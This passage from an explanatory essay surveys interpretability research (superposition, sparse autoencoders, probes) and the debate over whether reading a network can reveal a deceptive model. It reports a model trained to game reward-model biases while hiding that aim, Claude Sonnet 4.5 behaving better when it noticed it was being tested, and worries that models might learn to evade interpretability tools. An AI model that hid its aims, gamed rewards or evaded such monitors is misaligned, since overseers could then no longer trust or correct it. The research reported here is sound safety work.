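Such a neat reading could be wishful thinking, so Nanda and colleagues checked it in several ways. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that encode the input numbers. Only six of the 56 frequencies were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The final step depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 ReLU units, 433 closely followed a simple formula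 in the sines and cosines of one frequency. When the researchers replaced those units' outputs with the formulas, the error rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change.

They also edited the network's final scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the error much larger, and removing everything except those five cut it by 70 per cent. When they kept only the part of the unit activations that their explanation leaves out, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

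The raw-number claim holds for this network, since someone scrolling through its 227,000 numbers would not notice a circle, but the in-principle claim does not. People don't add by trigonometry, so the network's method of adding is also a small example of the strangeness that Yudkowsky expected in item 33 of his list, though its parts are familiar enough for a person to follow.

Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers traced how it had formed by measuring how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. The network memorised for about 1,400 passes, gradually built the circular algorithm until about pass 9,400, and then dropped what it had memorised. Weight decay, a part of the training, caused this last step by pushing all weights towards zero, which favours whichever solution needs smaller ones. The network's behaviour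 improved suddenly only during this clean-up, after the algorithm was already in place.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to spot a dangerous ability before it shows in behaviour. But these measurements require knowing the final algorithm in advance, and the researchers could not predict when the jump would come. They also said the analysis had taken a lot of manual effort and larger models would need automated methods.

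Others have since refined the result. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other mathematical operations, noting that the Fourier method was specific to modular addition. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found networks using either of two algorithms, a "Clock" like the one above and a less familiar "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claimed to find a single abstract algorithm for the task. The method has been slower to reach large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measurements most completely.

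### Why single units mean so little

Most units in the adding network follow a simple formula, but units in language models rarely have such a clear function. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A unit in InceptionV1, the image network that Olah had found comparatively easy to interpret, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

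*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can come about. The team included Olah and worked mainly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In superposition, a network gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. To test this, the team trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of made-up features through fewer units than features and then recover the list. Each feature was often absent (0) and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1.

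In the simplest case, one unit stores two features by holding the first minus the second. If h is the number in the unit, the network recovers the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). When the first is 0.7 and the second is absent, h is 0.7 and the network recovers both correctly, because the ReLU turns the wrong reading of −0.7 for the second into 0. When both are 0.7, h is 0 and both are lost. If each feature is independently absent 90 per cent of the time, they occur together only once in a hundred cases, so storing both causes very little error.

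Elhage and colleagues then gave a network five features of different importance and two units. When all the features were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. For a regular pentagon with one corner on the first unit's axis, the two units hold these numbers when a single feature is fully present:

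| Feature present | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| C | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| D | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| E | 0.309 | −0.951 |

If the first unit holds 0.309, then B, E or a weak A may be present. Nobody can tell which from that unit alone, but the two units together show which it is. The network reads each feature by measuring how far the activations point in that feature's direction. When only A is present, the readings are 1 for A, 0.309 for B and E, and −0.809 for C and D. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove most of the 0.309.

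Elhage and colleagues also calculated what share of a dimension each feature takes up. They squared the overlap between its direction and every feature's direction, including its own, added the squares, and divided 1 by the total. For the pentagon, the total is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so each feature takes up two-fifths of a dimension and the five together take up exactly two.

A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A real layer has thousands of units, so it has room for a very large number of overlapping directions. Networks can also compute with features stored this way. The researchers trained a network with 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs, although the straightforward method needs two units for each input. When the inputs were very rarely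 present, every unit responded to a mixture of them.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. If superposition does carry over, it is a serious obstacle to checking a model for safety. They wanted to be able to say with confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive. They thought the most promising route was to list all its features, because someone with a complete list could begin to show that certain circuits are absent. In a network without superposition, listing the units would list the features.

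They saw two basic approaches, which could be combined. One was to build models without superposition, and the other was to find the directions afterwards in an ordinary model. The first is a version of the comparative claim, since it means building a more readable network. Anthropic tried it for some time, but Bricken and colleagues reported that it had failed. Even in networks trained so that only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, units still had several meanings.

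They explained this with an example in which a text has one of four equally likely properties, each of which determines a different next token. The model has one unit, which is either on or off. If the unit responds only to the first property, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The standard measure of error for language models, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to the first two properties, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. The unit with two meanings gives the lower error, so training favors it.

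This is evidence against only one way of making networks readable, and MIRI might have had others in mind. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) has since built on the toy model to explain why larger models predict better.

### Building a dictionary

That left the second way. Bricken and colleagues looked for the directions with a sparse autoencoder. This small second network takes the activations x of one layer, rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and then tries to rebuild x from that sum:

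- fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ
- x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first line calculates the strength of each feature, using a matrix of weights Wₑ and biases b_d and bₑ. The ReLU ensures that no feature has a negative strength and that most have a strength of exactly zero. In the second line, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, which pushes the dictionary to be accurate. The second term adds up the strengths of the features, which favours explanations that use few of them, and λ sets how much this term counts.

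The pentagon shows why the second term is necessary. When B is fully present, the units hold 0.309 and 0.951. These values equal 1 × B, but they also equal 1.618 × A + 1.618 × C. Both are exact, so the first term is the same for both. The strengths add up to 1 for B alone and 3.236 for A and C together, so the penalty is lower for the true explanation, 1 × B.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If one feature should have strength 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest when its strength f is 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, for example, the autoencoder outputs 0.9.

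Bricken and colleagues first read a one-layer transformer this way, with 512 units in the layer they studied. They trained autoencoders on eight billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. The single unit that came closest to matching this feature responded to a mixture of languages. A second transformer, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a very similar feature.

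To judge the features more generally, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of features and units without knowing which was which. He gave each up to 14 points for how confident, consistent and specific an explanation he could find. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units, because he could not form a guess about the median unit. The difference is large, but it comes from one judge and 162 features and units.

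The researchers also had Claude write an explanation of each feature and then use it to predict which tokens the feature makes more likely. Its predictions were right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for units, against 50 per cent for guessing. As a control, they trained an autoencoder on a copy of the transformer with randomly shuffled weights. Most of the features they could interpret there responded to a single token, and the rest made little sense, so the more complex features found in the trained transformer reflect something it had learned.

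Steering gave the best evidence that the model uses these features. The researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue with more numbers, and held the Arabic feature at its highest value. The model produced Arabic text instead. Steering with other features also produced the kind of text they expected.

The researchers were least sure how much of the layer they had explained. To test this, they replaced its activations with the rebuilt ones and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. With 4,096 features, the rebuilt version kept 79 per cent of the layer's contribution, and with 131,072 it kept 94.5 per cent. They advised caution about these numbers, partly because they expected each further gain to need more and more features.

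Larger dictionaries also split features into narrower ones. Text in base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits, had one feature in the smallest dictionary and three in the next. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The split revealed something new about the model, but it also means there may be no single correct list of features.

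Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model. He found that the main results held up and that many features were interpretable. But more than half of his features activated extremely rarely and pointed in almost the same direction, which he could not explain.

Bricken and colleagues thought the method might work for the largest models, though training the autoencoder could cost more than training the model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They built dictionaries of up to 34 million features from activations halfway through the model. The paper reports that the same features responded to a concept in different languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. They also responded to both examples of a thing and abstract discussion of it. Changing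 a feature's strength steered the model in the way the researchers had predicted from their interpretation of the feature.

According to an online summary titled *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, the researchers examined some features by hand, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science, and judged the rest with automated methods. The hand-picked features show that the method can find clear ones, but only the automated scores are evidence about a typical feature. The dictionaries of features also covered only one point in the model, so even a perfect dictionary would not have explained the steps before and after that point.

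About two weeks later, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. They dropped the penalty and instead kept the k strongest features for each activation, setting the rest to zero. This directly controls how many features an explanation uses and avoids the shrinking effect described above. They also addressed the problem that many features in large dictionaries never become active, and kept nearly all of them in use.

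Gao and colleagues went beyond human judgement by testing whether a dictionary contained features they expected, whether short explanations could predict when a feature was active, and whether changing a feature had only a few effects on the model's output. They noted that language models learn so many concepts that an autoencoder has to be very large to recover all the relevant ones. Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out that it is hard to know how many concepts a model has learned.

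Within two years, researchers had gone from using sparse autoencoders on a toy network to using them on the best-known commercial models. This is strong evidence that large networks contain things a person can recognise, but much weaker evidence that anyone would soon understand a whole model. By 2025 several researchers had begun to doubt that sparse autoencoders were the right tool.

### Is full access enough?

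Others thought that developers did not need to understand a network to control it. Late in 2023, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published *AI is easy to control* on a new website for "AI optimists". In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023), who was much more pessimistic, gives the essay's main conclusion as a risk of about 1 per cent that AI will cause human extinction.

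Pope and Belrose argued that networks are "white boxes" because their makers can see and change every number in them, which nobody can do with a brain. A parent who wants an honest child has to rely on praise, punishment and example, and cannot directly weaken the connections in the child's brain that produced a lie. Gradient descent makes roughly this kind of change to a network, even if nobody knows what the weights mean. On this view, secret plotting would waste some of a network's capacity, and training would tend to put that capacity to better use.

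*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply to the essay, says that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them. It accepts that having the weights is a reason for hope and that people can probably work out what goes on inside AI systems eventually. But it doubts that they will do so in time, because interpretability research is slow and because of the order in which discoveries are likely to come.

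Pope answered that his critic had completely misunderstood the argument, which had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability. His answer is fair on this point. Developers who can access a network but not understand it can't inspect it for plots, but Pope and Belrose were arguing that training would remove the plots without any inspection.

Byrnes questioned that part, pointing out that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain does not necessarily overwrite it during the millions of thoughts in between. So the argument does not hold for every system that learns. Belrose denied that the argument depended on future AI resembling a language model. She thought it required only that developers optimise the system directly, as gradient descent does. Even without this, she thought, they would be better placed than with people because they could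 run many controlled experiments.

Nanda's adding network is a small piece of evidence for Pope and Belrose. Its memorised answers did no harm on the training examples, but training removed them, without anyone having to find them, once the circular algorithm could do the same job with smaller weights. They no longer helped enough to justify the larger weights they needed. In the toy calculation for item 27 of Yudkowsky's list, training likewise shrinks a plan that is useless for the task and keeps one that helps, without any detector. The white-box argument is therefore strong against plots that don't help a model do well in training, and weak if plotting does help, which is what Yudkowsky expects of capable systems.

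Access to the weights also does not solve the problem of testing. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that being able to read and write the weights does not let people control what an AI thinks about. If an AI is clever enough and people don't understand how it thinks, they may be unable to convince it that a simulated chance to take over is real.

### Would reading a network make it safe?

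A few months earlier, in August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had attacked safety researchers' hopes for interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He went through Nanda's long list of ways the field could reduce the risk from AI. Segerie said he had deliberately overstated his claims so that readers could disagree with precise points.

His case was not that networks are unreadable in principle. It was closer to the insufficiency claim. He had several objections:

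- Researchers mostly used interpretability to explain what a model had already done. It had been of little use in predicting anything, so he did not expect it to predict what future systems would do.
- It was a poor way to check a model for deception.
- Most of the goals on Nanda's list had more direct solutions, and it was better to pursue each one separately.
- If interpretability did work, it could help people build more powerful AI.
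- New concepts were more urgently needed, and interpretability was unlikely to supply them.

The first objection fits the modular addition result well. Nanda and colleagues could show that the algorithm formed before the behaviour changed only because they had already explained the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* confirms that researchers still typically work out their measurements at the end of training and then apply them to earlier versions of the network.

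The second depends on what an auditor has to establish. To prove that a model has a feature for deceiving its users, an auditor only needs to find that feature and show that it affects the model's behaviour, and the dictionary papers make this look possible. Proving that no such feature exists is much harder. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary missed 5.5 per cent of what one layer of a very weak model contributed, and a plan could be in the missing part or spread over features that each look harmless. None of this shows that auditing is useless, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers tested it on models with deliberately planted aims.

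Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented under the post that he strongly disagreed. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Segerie took each proposed use and asked whether it was convincing, and a list of possible uses of electricity written in 1800 would have done badly on that test. But the same argument could be made for any line of research, including ones that lead nowhere, so it can't show that interpretability deserved more effort than competing research.

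Segerie objected that interpretability could make AI more powerful, and that training a model against an interpretability tool also trains it to fool the tool. Another reply to Segerie was that both objections apply to any technique for building aligned models, so they are no reason to prefer other techniques. He offered alternatives, such as other measures against deception and AI designed to imitate human reasoning, but a commenter on his post complained that he had mostly asserted their value without arguing for it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* called the post well argued but disagreed with its conclusion.

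Segerie later said that some of his claims had become incorrect. He had come to think interpretability was more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, though he still saw big problems with them. He did not change his mind about what the safety field should work on first.

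## 2025 and 2026: MIRI's later statements and the researchers' own estimates

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated MIRI's case for general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a long online supplement. Their central image is now growth, and the second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". In the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 2*, they write that AIs, though they are code running on computers, break many of the assumptions people make about human inventions. Engineers know how to run the process that adjusts the numbers, but not how the resulting AI does what it does.

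They compare this with explaining a car's differential, the part that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. An answer about quantum fields would be true but unhelpful, because the person asking wants to know how the gears fit together. Yudkowsky and Soares think that explaining an AI by its weights, its activations and the rule of gradient descent is unhelpful in the same way. Someone could understand all three and still be unable to explain why the AI did something unexpected.

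### How far along the field is

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea what went on inside the matrices. The supplement's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* also opens with "No", but the rest is more measured. He and Soares say they are fans of interpretability research. They recall advising a major philanthropic foundation about ten years earlier to spend a billion dollars on the field if it could work out how, and they would still give that advice. They guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to being able to tackle the big problems in AI.

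They don't explain how one would measure this, so the figures are closer to an impression than a calculation. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, this research has been going on for over a decade. If the field covered a fiftieth of the distance in ten years and kept the same speed, it would need another 490 years. If its total progress doubled every year instead, it would need about six years on the more optimistic figure and about twelve on the more pessimistic one. Someone could accept the guess and still be fairly hopeful, but Yudkowsky and Soares are not, partly because each new generation of models is much more complex than the last, so the distance keeps growing.

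Their standard for real understanding is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They say its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. They think interpretability has not reached a thousandth of that level, though they admit that they did not calculate this figure either. But Deep Blue only played chess, so it differs from a language model in how much it can do as well as in how people made it. The comparison doesn't separate these two differences, and the dispute over easier alternatives was about how to separate them.

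The work that impressed Yudkowsky most came from Transluce, an independent research laboratory. In late 2024 many language models wrongly answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce's researchers had recorded which pieces of text most strongly activated each neuron in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another AI to summarise those records in English. They asked the model which number was bigger and read the summaries for the most active neurons. Some mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and in a Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

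Yudkowsky writes that he applauded hard, because he had never before seen anyone find an influence inside a language model's numbers and remove it to fix a mistake. He adds that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line Python program, which is true, although a program that short could not have held the conversation.

### An alarm without a remedy

Yudkowsky and Soares report that several people in the AI industry, including a few laboratory heads, have told them that an AI could not deceive its makers because they would read its mind. They answer in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, which covers much the same ground as items 25 to 27 of the AGI Ruin list. They argue that people are currently bad at reading AI systems. The chain of thought that newer models write before answering is easier to read than the network, but it can mislead, and it leaves plenty of room for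 hidden thoughts. Using AIs to watch other AIs is also difficult, because a weak AI probably could not follow the thoughts, and one clever enough to follow them might itself be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the researchers heroes, but ask what would happen if the researchers built alarms that caught some deceptive thoughts. Would everyone stop, or would engineers retrain the AI until the alarms went quiet? Reading an AI's thoughts, they write, is "helpful, but it's not a solution". They make the insufficiency claim more plainly here than Yudkowsky did in 2022.

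They support it with the example of OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate answered critics of the hull by pointing to its sensors, which measured sound and strain. In 2018 its director of marine operations warned that monitoring was not enough when a hull could fail in milliseconds, and the company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain. Nobody at OceanGate treated it as an emergency, and in June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, the supplement's page on the case, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that OceanGate had no mature theory of such hulls and so could not tell which readings were dangerous.

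The story only partly fits their argument. A theory would have helped OceanGate repair the hull or design a better one, but the company didn't need a theory to stop diving after a bang and a lasting change in the readings. An alarm that nobody can interpret in detail can still be a good reason to stop, if somebody has the authority and the will to do so. Whether AI developers would stop depends on companies and governments, and Yudkowsky and Soares think poorly of their record so far.

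In 2022, Yudkowsky had described the contents of GPT-3 as very likely "incredibly alien". According to the supplement, the strangeness lies mostly in the future. Today's AIs probably think fairly basic and shallow thoughts compared with a superintelligence, and their thoughts will become harder to follow as the systems get smarter. This is closer to Olah's 2019 guess.

Yudkowsky and Soares started working on alignment before it was clear that gradient descent would become the main way to build AI. At the time, they thought it "a decent bet" that people would work out how intelligence functions in the course of building it. They still think that designers with a mature theory of intelligence might be able to build alarms that helped them find and repair flaws, but they no longer propose such a design as a solution. They see no technical solution within reach and conclude that humanity has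 to back off.

### A test with a deadline

Yudkowsky also made his pessimism testable by posting a question on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money: *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern…* It resolves "yes" only if someone finds a pattern in a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006, a year he chose because it came before the rise of deep learning. Yudkowsky alone judges whether a finding counts.

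He lists several results that would not count. One is a well-known result in which researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. He excludes it because early AI programs could already represent the fact that a tower is in a city. Finding that a model stores places as coordinates would not count either, though he would regard it as a mighty triumph. Nor would finding that a model had reinvented a standard statistical method, such as predicting from the most similar known cases. He wants to know whether anyone can decode part of what lets these models do things that no program could do in 2006. According to a note added in January 2025, one example is talking like a person.

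In early May 2026 the market stood at 26 per cent for "yes". Two months later Anthropic published *A global workspace in language models* (2026), about a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report on and use for many purposes. When the pattern for "France" is active, for instance, Claude can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still chatted normally but did much worse at more demanding thinking. This is impressive as a reading of a network, but it probably would not count on Yudkowsky's terms, because the researchers took the idea of a global workspace from decades-old theories of human consciousness.

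In July 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cast doubt on even the Eiffel Tower result. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the edit had probably added a new fact strong enough to override the old one, rather than replacing it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model would answer "Rome".

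Nanda also mentioned work by Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues, who extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions. People had never discovered these ideas for themselves. Sharkey and colleagues hope for similar lessons from networks that predict how proteins fold. AlphaZero is not a language model, so this work cannot settle Yudkowsky's question, but people were able to learn at least some of AlphaZero's alien concepts.

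The market measures something narrower than safety. If a researcher caught a model planning to kill its operators, the question would still resolve "no", because people understood plans and lies long before 2006. It could also resolve "yes" because someone decoded how a model invents jokes, which might reveal nothing about whether the model was plotting. A "no" at the end of 2026 would therefore support Yudkowsky's view that researchers cannot explain what is new about these systems, but it would be little evidence about whether they can detect dangerous behavior.

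### Amodei's race

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is on the other side of the debate, but he conceded nearly everything Yudkowsky had said about the tools of the time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), published five months before the book, he described what researchers see inside a model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers". When a model summarises a document, he wrote, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses one word over another. He called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Yudkowsky and Soares cite him, along with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in support of their case.

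He also agreed with item 31 of Yudkowsky's list, that behaviour is poor evidence about a model that deceives. He wrote that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is a bit like trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

But Amodei thought the field was close to a breakthrough. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so at most about 3 per cent were known. Researchers had also begun to trace circuits. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. People had found only a small number of these circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a single model to contain millions. He wanted to build something like a medical scanner for AI that would be very likely to reveal a tendency to lie or seek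 power, among many other faults. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

His estimate of five to ten years, made in April 2025, puts the scanner between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, and his estimate for the scanner was right, the scanner would come at least three years too late. He called the situation a race and said it was basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

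Amodei had three proposals for winning the race. Companies, universities and independent researchers should work more on interpretability. Governments should require developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. And the United States should limit China's access to advanced chips, since a lead of one or two years might let democracies use some of it to finish the scanner. That lead would cover only part of a three-year gap, but Amodei argued that the race is not all-or-nothing, because each advance lets developers diagnose more problems. He also had other reasons to favour these measures. He had long supported the chip restrictions because he wanted democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI, and Anthropic hoped that its interpretability work would give it a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations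 for decisions.

### DeepMind lowers its aim

Nanda's team had already become less hopeful about one of the main methods behind this optimism, sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported a test of whether these features helped with a practical task, detecting prompts whose author intended harm.

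They used a linear probe for comparison. To build one, researchers collect activations from prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then find the single direction that best separates the two groups. The team trained the detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector using about twenty features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

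The autoencoders did help the researchers notice faults in their data, such as differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues concluded that the method had some use but was unlikely to transform the field, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. According to Nanda, the autoencoders for one family of small models, Gemma 2, had taken 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as training GPT-3.

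The probe's success is good news for monitoring, because it takes little enough compute to run on every request. But it needs labelled examples. Researchers can write thousands of harmful prompts, but nobody has a collection of thoughts from a capable model that was really plotting against its makers. Yudkowsky asks for a detector of that kind of plotting in item 25 of his list.

Nanda had once hoped for a complete account of how networks work. By the July interview he thought this ambition was probably dead, and he had moved from expecting a low chance of an enormous benefit to expecting a high chance of a medium one. He described a common argument that people can never trust "inscrutable sequences of matrices" without interpreting them, and that interpretation would then make them confident that a model isn't deceptive. He rejected the second part outright, and thought no other field of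 safety research should be expected to provide such confidence either.

He had given his reasons that spring. The tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing to check their findings against. Models seem to have some clean structure and a long tail of messy special cases. A clever system might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools could not follow them. He also thought it seemed extremely hard to show that a model contains no deceptive circuit.

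In his summary of the interview, Wiblin describes the remaining hope as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a plan surfaces three times, and the tools have an independent chance of catching it each time. If it uses a concept they recognise, it escapes notice only once in a thousand cases. Plans that use a concept they do not recognise always escape, so about one plan in ten gets through overall. Nanda has suggested, as a rough definition, that a highly reliable safeguard would stop a catastrophe 99.9 per cent of the time. A tool that catches nine plans in ten falls far short of that but is far better than nothing, so he would combine it with other safeguards that fail in different ways, such as having a second model read the chain of thought.

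In early December 2025 his team made the change of direction official in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would choose specific safety problems, try the simplest methods first and judge its work by measurable results on current models. The paper's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often noticed when it was being tested and behaved better as a result. Anthropic's researchers partly corrected for this by changing the model's activations along a direction derived from one pair of contrasting prompts, although they understood very little of what else was going on in the model.

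The team gave several reasons for thinking a complete account of a large network was still far out of reach. Features overlap across layers as well as within them. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which spoils the experiment. Models now work through long chains of text and calls to outside software, so a lot of their computation no longer happens in a single pass. Under the heading "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", the team answered "Maybe?" and then agreed that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering.

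Other researchers thought this premature. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on GPT-4's features, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the ambitious programme was far from dead. He pointed to steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and that match what the network really does. A commenter on the post answered that full human understanding seemed unattainable, because reality is very detailed, AIs inherit much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it. By mid-2026 the pragmatic approach had drawn a different complaint. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability against cheaper methods that never look inside a model, the work that survives will be the work that outperforms those methods, rather than the work that produces understanding.

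### Where the camps part

On the six claims from the first section, the positions of 2025 compare as follows.

| Claim | Yudkowsky and Soares | Amodei | Nanda and his team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-number | Accept | Accepts | Accept |
| Current-tools | Accept | Accepts | Accept, but think today's tools already catch some problems |
| In-time | Accept | Thinks the race is winnable | Accept it for full understanding, reject it for useful partial understanding |
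| In-principle | Do not assert it | Rejects it | Nanda leans towards a limited version, without much confidence |
| Comparative | Think a mature theory might have led to designs that are easier to check | Agrees that ordinary software is more transparent, and proposes no replacement | Say that more readable models show no sign of becoming cheap enough |
| Insufficiency | Accept | Expects scans to guide the treatment | Accept that reading is not enough on its own |

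The fourth row gives Nanda's suspicion that human researchers would never make interpretability truly reliable, however far the field progressed. Surprisingly, this is a stronger claim about the limits of reading networks than any in the AGI Ruin list. He immediately hedged it, since he could not predict what thousands of AI systems doing interpretability research might find. The limited version of his claim concerns near-certainty about a system much smarter than people, and it leaves room for reading most of what matters in weaker ones.

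Amodei and MIRI disagree most about how to use what researchers read inside a model. Amodei imagines developers scanning a model, adjusting its training and scanning it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after giving a drug. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this loop because a model, unlike a tumour, could learn to avoid detection. As with item 27 of the AGI Ruin list, the objection is weaker if developers hold back some tests that never influence the training.

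They also start from different beliefs about whether anyone can stop AI development. Amodei calls the technology's progress inexorable and writes, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He therefore sees the poor state of interpretability tools as a reason to improve them quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI development has to stop, and research on features or circuits can't settle that part of the argument.

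Nanda partly agrees with each side. He expects partial reading to be most useful for systems that are powerful but not yet superhuman, which people may still be able to test and contain. He is pessimistic about every method for superintelligence, and in 2025 he saw three options: not building it, relying on weaker AI systems to research better safeguards first, or taking the risk of deploying it without reliable safeguards.

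## 2025 and 2026: experiments on finding a model's hidden aims

Researchers have no models known to be plotting harm on which to test their detection methods, so they make substitutes. One group trains a model to pursue an aim its developers would not want and not to reveal it. A second group, which is not told the aim, then tries to find it. Olah's team had played a version of this auditing game with image networks. Since 2025 researchers have played it with language models, and the results are the closest thing to an experimental answer to the question in item 25 of Yudkowsky's list, whether anyone can tell that a model is planning harm.

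### A model that tried to please its grader

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built the model that several later experiments started from. They exploited a weakness in a common way of training chatbots, which uses a second network, called a reward model, to score the chatbot's answers roughly as a human judge would. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can get high scores by catering to them.

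*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks's team trained a model on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models. According to the study, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and answers about the law that include a reminder to call 9-1-1. The team then trained the model to cater to some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them, so it did not reveal its motives when people asked.

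The model also began to cater to biases on the list that the team had never trained it to satisfy. It seems to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, which makes it a better stand-in for a scheming model than one with a few bad habits, though this aim is very different from an aim of killing people.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that looked for the model's hidden aim found it. Marks's own team reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) that the three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The notes to Wiblin's interview with Nanda attribute the success to sparse autoencoders.

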